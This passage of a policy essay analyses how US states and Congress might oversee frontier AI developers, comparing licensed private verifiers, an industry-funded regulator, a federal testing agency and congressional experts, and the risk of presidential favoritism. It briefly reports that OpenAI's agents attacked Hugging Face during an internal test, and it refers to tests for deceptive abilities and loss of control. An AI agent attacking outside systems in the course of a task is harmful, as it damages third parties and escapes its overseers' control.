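An attorney general with a grudge couldn't do much either. He can't stop a company from releasing a model, and he has to prove a specific failure in court, such as a missing audit or a false statement about risk. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour.

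The law does less to prevent favoritism. If the attorney general ignores a friend's violation, nobody else can sue under the act. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the state's yearly report, due from 2029, will combine incidents without naming companies. The audits will be public, though developers can redact trade secrets and security details. If an auditor finds that a company broke its own safety plan, reporters could at least ask why the attorney general didn't sue.

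Illinois developers will also choose their own auditors, so the auditors will depend on repeat business, as auditors in Gujarat did. But the act forbids auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, and it bars making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

### The parties behind the laws

State oversight has limited political variety, since Democratic governors signed all three frontier laws. Republican-led Texas and Utah also regulate AI, but the Texas law mostly concerns matters such as telling patients when they are dealing with AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). For now the three states offer a check on a Republican president, but their officials might be less eager to expose a federal failure under a Democratic one.

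The Illinois law had support from both parties. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state's House passed it unanimously. Anthropic was the first AI developer to support it, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI backed it too. Governor Pritzker may have believed in the law and also welcomed the contrast it made with the president. He used the signing to attack his opponents in Washington, and Capitol News Illinois quotes him saying that many in Congress and the White House were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

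In the November 2026 elections, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, Lau and colleagues reported. These results may lead to more state AI laws, but they also mean that more of the officials enforcing those laws will belong to the same party.

### The federal attempt to override the states

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump tried to preempt them by executive order, without Congress. Among other things, the order told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous.

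That order is an example of using one power for another purpose, because rural internet access has nothing to do with whether a California developer should publish a safety plan. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the president's effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

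In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit states' power to regulate AI. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and decide where companies build data centers. Sacks argued that 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation. That is an ordinary policy argument, although the AI industry has also spent campaign money in support of the same position.

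Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but set federal rules stricter than those in Illinois. Licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months, and penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established the Commerce Department's testing center in law and given it $300 million over three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

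The stricter rules would have depended on a single federal office whose leaders the president could probably dismiss. If those leaders were lenient with a favored company, the states would have had no power over how it developed its models until the freeze ended. By November Trahan was reworking another bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would let states make up for a lenient federal regulator, but it would not protect developers from an unreasonably strict state.

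### Are several overseers better than one?

A company with powerful political allies in Washington may have none in Brussels or Springfield, Illinois. Suppose, hypothetically, that three governments each test a dangerous model, and that each has a 40 percent chance of keeping quiet about the danger to please the developer. If their reasons for silence are unrelated, the chance that all three keep quiet is about 6 percent. If all three depend on the White House for access, they may keep quiet together, and that chance could be as high as 40 percent.

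Something like this happened in 2026. The British institute kept publishing after the American center stopped, so the public still learned something about frontier models. But if Politico's sources are right, the White House then tried to decide when the British could see those models. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so it has less reason than the United States to protect a national champion. Still, its independence from American politics was less useful than it seemed as long as it needed American permission to see the models.

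The calculation changes if the governments can also block models. If each of three governments has a 10 percent chance of blocking a safe model because it dislikes the developer, the chance that at least one does so is 27 percent. Additional testers who can only publish results mostly protect against favoritism, but additional regulators who can restrict a model also create more opportunities to persecute developers, although each can usually close only its own market.

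These governments differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which arrangement works best. Britain's institute has more money than the American center, weaker legal powers than the EU's AI Office and no large domestic developer to protect. Any of these might explain what it publishes. The AI Office has had its powers for only a few months, and the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. The cases can show that something is possible, such as a ministry's own testers publishing an alarming result, but not how often it will happen.

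More overseers also bring more political agendas. An ambitious attorney general may sue a famous AI company for the publicity, while a governor whose state depends on the industry may choose not to act. Like the state bank examiners who worried about their local economy, officials in California have a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one than officials in Illinois, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California.

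Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in May 2026 that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Lawyers disagree about how much of a patchwork the frontier AI laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Companies can probably reuse most of their paperwork in all three states today, but this will get harder if each new state adds a requirement, as Illinois did with audits.

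Illinois's act includes a partial solution. If the federal government adopts audit and reporting rules at least as strict as the act's, the state can let developers follow those instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates Illinois law, so the state's attorney general can sue even if federal officials decline to. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, and a president who wanted to excuse a friend could not fire the state attorney general for suing.

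## Proposals for separating the checking from the politics

Illinois will let developers follow federal audit rules instead of its own once there are federal rules at least as strict. Congress hadn't passed any by early December 2026. Companies, campaigners and lawmakers had made many proposals, most of which use one or more of four designs: private verifiers licensed by the government, an industry-funded regulator, a federal agency that does its own testing, and a staff of experts who work for Congress.

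To compare the proposals, suppose two companies want to release new models in the same week. The chief executive of one is a friend of the president and a major donor to his party, while the chief executive of the other attacks the president on television. Each model breaks into a simulated power company's network in 30 of 100 attempts, so a fair system would hold back both or neither.

| | Private verifiers | Industry-funded regulator | Federal testing agency | Experts for Congress |
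|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress or a federal agency | The regulator, under a federal agency | The agency, within limits set by Congress | Nobody; the experts only advise |
| Who tests | Competing private organizations | The regulator | Mainly government staff | Nobody; the experts study other people's results |
| Who pays | Developers | Developers | Mostly taxpayers | Taxpayers |
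| Who can stop a release | A federal official or a court | Possibly the regulator, once review is compulsory | Depends on the proposal | Nobody |
| Who can dismiss whom | The president can dismiss the official who licenses verifiers; a developer can usually drop its verifier | The president can dismiss the heads of the supervising agency | The president can dismiss the agency's head | Congress controls appointments |
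| Easiest way to apply pressure | Threaten a verifier's license | Lean on the supervising agency | Replace the head or delay a test | Cut the budget |

### Private verifiers

Under the first design, the government decides what counts as too dangerous and licenses private verifiers to test for it. Developers usually choose and pay their verifier. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call such a system a "regulatory market" because the verifiers compete for clients. Dean Ball's version is voluntary, but a developer that let a licensed verifier check it would gain some protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models.

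Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, thinks *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the case for it. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, he argues that reformers should protect the facts from politics instead of trying to keep politics out of decisions. Under his proposal, the Commerce Department's testing center would develop tests, check that they work and publish its findings. Verifiers would test models against limits set by Congress or a federal agency and report to the center. Politicians would still decide how safe models must be and when to halt a release.

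In the imaginary case, each company's verifier would report 30 successes in 100 attempts. The commerce secretary could still block only the critic's model, but he would have to explain why, and a state could use the same kind of evidence to act against the ally's model. This works only if the reports reach people who don't work for the president.

It also works only if the reports are honest, and a developer that chooses and pays its verifier can put pressure on that verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated them. An agency that gave low ratings could expect to lose the bank's next deal to a competitor, while the investors who relied on the ratings had no say in who gave them. Many bonds with top ratings later lost most of their value. Wilf-Townsend counts this reliance on rating agencies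 among the causes of the crisis. He also cites pollution auditors in Gujarat, who reported more honestly once the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them.

Freedman expects competition to make verifiers better at measuring risk, because the best ones will earn the right to keep working. But the rating agencies also competed, and if developers choose their verifiers, a verifier can win clients through leniency as well as skill. A developer in a hurry to release a model may prefer leniency.

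The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes several remedies in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator manages, and the fund would pay the verifiers. Verifiers would have to rotate, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. In a mature market, each developer would have two verifiers for each kind of risk, one it chooses and one the government assigns. A marked difference between their findings would lead to a review, much as a gap between the findings of state and federal bank examiners can reveal leniency.

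A limit on how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer is hard to apply to frontier AI. If there are five large developers and a verifier works only for them, at least one must provide 20 percent or more of its revenue, so the limit can't be lower than that. To meet a 20 percent limit, the verifier would have to earn the same amount from each of the five. ARI says the limit should fit the size of the market, which in practice probably means a loose limit.

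ARI also disagrees with Ball about lawsuits. It would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination, and would make verifiers liable for negligence once the public depends on their work. Ball's approach would make developers more willing to join, but ARI's gives verifiers a stronger reason to be careful. If examinations are compulsory, developers don't need a reward for taking part, so ARI's approach makes more sense for the most dangerous models.

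### Licenses as a political lever

Private verifiers are harder for a president to dismiss than officials are, but somebody in government has to license them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Under Secretary could therefore hint that a verifier's license is in doubt after it finds that a model from a critic of the administration is safe enough, but praise the efficiency of a verifier that reaches the same conclusion about an ally's model.

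The bill requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The summary doesn't mention a similar report on the verifiers' independence from the administration, though Congress could easily ask for one.

Wilf-Townsend's partial answer is that an official who grants a license every few years has fewer chances to interfere than one who directs a staff every day. Congress could make licenses last a long time and require a formal process to end them, though this would also make it harder to remove a verifier that is bad at its job. Having more than one licensing authority would help too. Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills on independent verification, so a verifier that lost a federal license for political reasons might keep working under a state one, though its results would carry less weight with the federal government.

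The FRONTIER Act also makes it harder to separate measurement from politics. Under the act, verifiers must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but it must also weigh the value of getting new medicines sooner, which is the kind of judgment Freedman wants to leave to politicians. An earlier draft from June gave the government more of this judgment. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favor of the draft, explains that the testing center would define acceptable risk with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would have a more technical job, but the White House could influence the standard.

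### Who counts as an independent evaluator?

The people best able to test frontier models often have ties to those who build them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One target of this criticism is METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

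METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Its defenders add that AI safety research has always been a small field and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to the work. These are good answers to the suggestion that someone bought METR's conclusions, but they don't fully remove the concern about personal ties. Courts and regulators often ask people to step aside because of such ties, even when nobody doubts their honesty.

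Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Many of its members think AI could threaten humanity's survival. This complaint is about beliefs more than money. An evaluator who fears human extinction may interpret an ambiguous result too harshly, which is the opposite of the leniency that hoping for a job at OpenAI would encourage.

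An official who controls licenses could dismiss any finding he dislikes by calling the evaluator biased. If it found an ally's model dangerous, he could cite its staff's ties to effective altruism, and if it cleared a critic's model, he could cite their previous employers. Applying the same conflict-of-interest rules to all evaluators would limit this. Evaluators could disclose their staff's investments, recent employers and close family ties, and not evaluate companies where these create a conflict. A second team with a different background could repeat the most important tests. Excluding people for their opinions about AI risk would be harder to defend, because everyone qualified to do the work probably has some.

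Evaluators without these ties may have other conflicts of interest. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that tests AI systems for clients. It has no obvious connection to effective altruism, but it depends on government contracts, which gives it a reason not to displease an administration. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. The reviewers would be motivated to find faults, but fierce competition makes the idea unlikely to be adopted.

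### A FINRA for AI

American brokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It isn't technically part of the government, but it gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, it would be required before a model could be released in the United States.

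Industry money would let the body pay technical experts far more than the civil service can. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are usually bitter rivals. Three days after he published it, Eastland and Cook reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that proposal, a new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. Trump hadn't yet looked at the proposal.

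It is unclear what became of the Treasury proposal. In mid-September one account said the Treasury still wanted it, but with the regulator reporting to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The accord relies on auditors the companies hire and doesn't create a regulator. The idea could return in the president's AI task force report. The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk, according to Hindustan Times.

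A regulator run by the industry could write rules that suit the industry. Suppose the other developers in the imaginary case already sell models that succeed in 25 of 100 attempts. If they set the limit at 28, their own models pass and the two new ones have to wait. The rule would look neutral because it applied equally to the ally and the critic, but it would mainly protect the companies that wrote it from competition.

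FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection can weaken if the public members develop their own conflicts of interest. On a board with six public members and five from industry, one public member who hopes to work for a developer can give the industry a majority.

FINRA also doesn't depend on any single broker, because it oversees thousands of firms. If five AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget and could threaten to withdraw both its money and its models. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying funding and access together in multi-year agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly stop providing either. They also propose funding standards-writing entirely from outside the industry. Developers could fund shared testing equipment while research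 institutes and civil-rights groups ran the evaluations, which would make the design much less like FINRA.

Testing frontier AI would also require more secrecy than FINRA's inspections. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a test of a frontier model could reveal a new way to attack a power grid. Foreign spies would be very interested in a body with early access to every developer's models. If intelligence agencies took over the body's security, they might end up controlling its work too. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearances could tell the testers about current threats without writing the tests. The public would see overall ratings, the developer would see the detailed findings, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details.

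A president could still put pressure on such a body through the SEC, whose members he can now dismiss. After the midterms, Trump announced that the SEC's chairman would soon make companies use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The SEC didn't immediately say what it planned to do, and it would probably need a formal rule to require the term. The choice of term is a small matter, but the announcement suggests that Trump expects the agency to carry out his wishes. In the imaginary case, he could ask the SEC to question the regulator's approval of the critic's model. The Constitution makes this hard to prevent, because a private regulator can bind companies only if a government agency can overrule it.

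### Standards that no official writes

On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, treats this as a warning. He argues that since *Slaughter*, any federal AI regulator would answer to the president, so proposals for a cabinet agency, an office that can block releases or a FINRA under the Treasury would all leave oversight under an official whom the president can fire.

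Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the way accountants developed international standards. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London that ran like a club for decades. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a board separate from the companies paying for it replaced the committee. Members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and received salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

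An AI board of this kind could write a standard, and outside auditors could check whether each developer had met it. The president couldn't rewrite the standard for a developer that had criticized him. Developers could adopt the standard without waiting for Congress, and states or foreign governments could require it. This is an advantage while the president opposes regulation, since he is unlikely to sign a law that limits his own role.

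The accounting profession, however, took 28 years to separate the board from the industry, and did so under pressure from a powerful government regulator. AI would need similar pressure, and the president can now tell the SEC whether to apply it. Accountants also had long experience of measuring profits and debts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. An early AI standard might have to focus on how companies test and monitor their models, because a fixed score would soon be out of date.

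A standards board also can't stop a release. If both models in the imaginary case failed the standard, the public would know, but the ally and the critic could both go ahead unless a government required compliance. The president could then use another power, such as export controls, against only one of them.

### A federal agency bound by statute

The remaining way to get binding decisions is for government staff to do the testing under a statute that limits what their superiors can do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and ARI both recommend versions of this but disagree about who should be able to stop a release.

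OpenAI proposes making the Commerce Department's testing center permanent and eventually requiring it to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. Developers would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

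In the imaginary case, both companies could release their models, and both would have to reveal the 30 successful attacks. The president couldn't use the center to keep the critic's model off the market. He could still hurt the critic a little by delaying its test, because OpenAI also wants federal agencies to avoid models without a recognized safety evaluation. But this protection also means that two dangerous models might go on sale. Publicity might persuade the companies to wait, though neither would want to wait if the other didn't.

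In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement is only as strong as the center's ability to finish on time. A president who wanted to help the ally could leave the center short of testers until the deadline passed. Khan also objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", a term several of its proposals depend on, and that it would have the center develop some of its methods with the companies it measures. She is right to worry about OpenAI's proposal to override state laws, since states could lose their rules before the federal replacement worked. She adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse releases that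 fail its tests.

ARI also wants stronger powers, but would set more detailed limits on them. The government would set minimum standards for developers' safety plans and test whether the companies met them. Its examiners would watch the largest developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Congress would list five areas of risk in the statute, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Officials could add areas but not remove them, and new standards couldn't give the public less protection than earlier ones. States could set stricter standards, and the system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

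A minimum standard that officials can't lower would make it harder to excuse the ally. It would protect the critic less, because officials could still raise the standard just before the critic released a model. Requiring new standards to take effect on fixed dates for everyone would make that harder. ARI's two-verifier system has a similar weakness, since the government could assign a lenient second verifier to the ally and a harsh one to the critic. Choosing the second verifier by lottery, as in Gujarat, would prevent that.

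These proposals would not protect the center's director from political pressure. OpenAI wants the director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. The June draft of the federal bill had the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The president could replace a director who resisted, so the center's independence would still depend heavily on how precisely Congress wrote the statute.

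### The bills in December 2026

Several bills in Congress combine these designs. The table shows what the main ones would do:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who checks | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) on the first version | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
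| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Private verifiers | A Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | The National Security Agency | The government, if a developer ignores the NSA's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies report incidents | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would let the testing center limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and it would make developers liable for some unintended harm their models do to others. The limits on growth could address a serious danger, but officials could also badly damage a critic's company by applying them selectively.

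The bill's timetable adds to this risk. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, routine tests would begin around September 2028, just before a presidential election. Until then, officials could halt models without the regular test evidence needed to judge whether they were using that power fairly.

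The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so delay would hurt the critic. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the NSA didn't finish reviewing it within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He may be right about secret threats, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In the imaginary case, officials could help the ally by missing the deadline and hinder the critic by recommending expensive changes. Publishing whatever the testers had found by the deadline would make both tactics harder to hide.

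The FRONTIER Act would impose the fewest federal requirements. FAI, a think tank that favors the bill, likes that licensed experts could adapt as the technology changed, while the Commerce Department would step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive audit reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a state could pursue the ally even if the federal government did nothing. One weakness is that the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write three sets of rules. The title of an online critique states its main complaint: *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

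Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Trahan had published only a summary of her revised version, which would let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, so the bill with the most detailed limits on emergency powers has lost its Republican co-sponsor for now.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that don't pass by January. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party group on AI safety already has more than two dozen House members. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that could slow the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing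 uncertain. Trump might prefer a bill that gives his commerce secretary new powers to one that mainly limits the secretary's powers, which is a reason for lawmakers to keep the new powers and the limits in the same bill.

### Emergencies

A good routine system won't help much if officials can avoid it by declaring an emergency. But they need some way to act quickly, and the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both provide one, with different limits.

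The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days and would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding. For each order, the secretary would have to state the basis and what would end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Under ARI's plan, an order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

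The June export controls on Anthropic's models began on a Friday evening and lasted 18 days. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to go to court by Monday evening. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered all 18 days without a final written finding, although Anthropic could have asked for a hearing. ARI's limit protects a critic better, but it requires judges to assess technical evidence very quickly, and a dangerous model might become available again if the government couldn't prepare its case over a weekend.

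The FRONTIER Act would also bar any other part of the federal government from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be one of its most useful protections, because it would stop officials from choosing whichever power has the fewest safeguards. But an official could still restrict a model by giving a different reason. The June letter mentioned foreign military intelligence services, so a similar letter might still be possible under export law. If Congress also passed the Kill Switch Act without reconciling the two bills, Homeland Security would have its own emergency power.

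Emergency rules can also fail to cover real emergencies. The Kill Switch Act covers models that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

Favoritism is harder to deal with, because an official can help an ally by not declaring an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive every emergency order, but the summary doesn't say whether it would also receive the verifiers' warnings. If it did, members could see if the secretary had received the same warning about two models and acted on only one.

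### Experts who work for Congress

Members of Congress would need help to understand such warnings. They once had their own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to provide nonpartisan advice on science and technology. A board split equally between the parties oversaw it. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and lawmakers now often rely on lobbyists, the executive branch and a small group of outside experts, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*.

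Asterisk recommends reviving the office or creating something like it. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so a few years ago, and R Street, a free-market think tank, has also argued for it. The constitutional risk is smaller than for a regulator because the experts would advise Congress rather than give orders to companies.

In the imaginary case, these experts could compare the two test reports and tell Congress that officials had treated equal risks differently, but they couldn't hold back either model. Telling Congress would be especially useful when officials had favored the ally, since the ally wouldn't complain and the critic might not know the details.

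The experts would have to get the reports, and without a law giving them access, they might depend on the officials whose decisions they were supposed to check. Asterisk also supports a bill to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies, even if nobody has broken a law. If the Labor Department didn't decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. This would give an engineer at the ally's company some protection if she revealed a danger that officials preferred to ignore, though the department could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline.

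Asterisk's more ambitious proposal is a federal network of technical experts for state attorneys general, based at the Federal Trade Commission. States would benefit from the help, but basing the network there is risky now that the president can dismiss the agency's leaders. The states could share their own team instead, though they would have to agree on how to pay for it.

Spreading expertise this widely can also slow down a government with good policies, as Asterisk acknowledges. Experts who work for Congress would face pressure from Congress. A majority that opposed the president might request a report on the ally's model but not on the critic's. The board's equal party membership would make this harder, but it wouldn't stop Congress from cutting off the office's funding, which is how it closed the original office.
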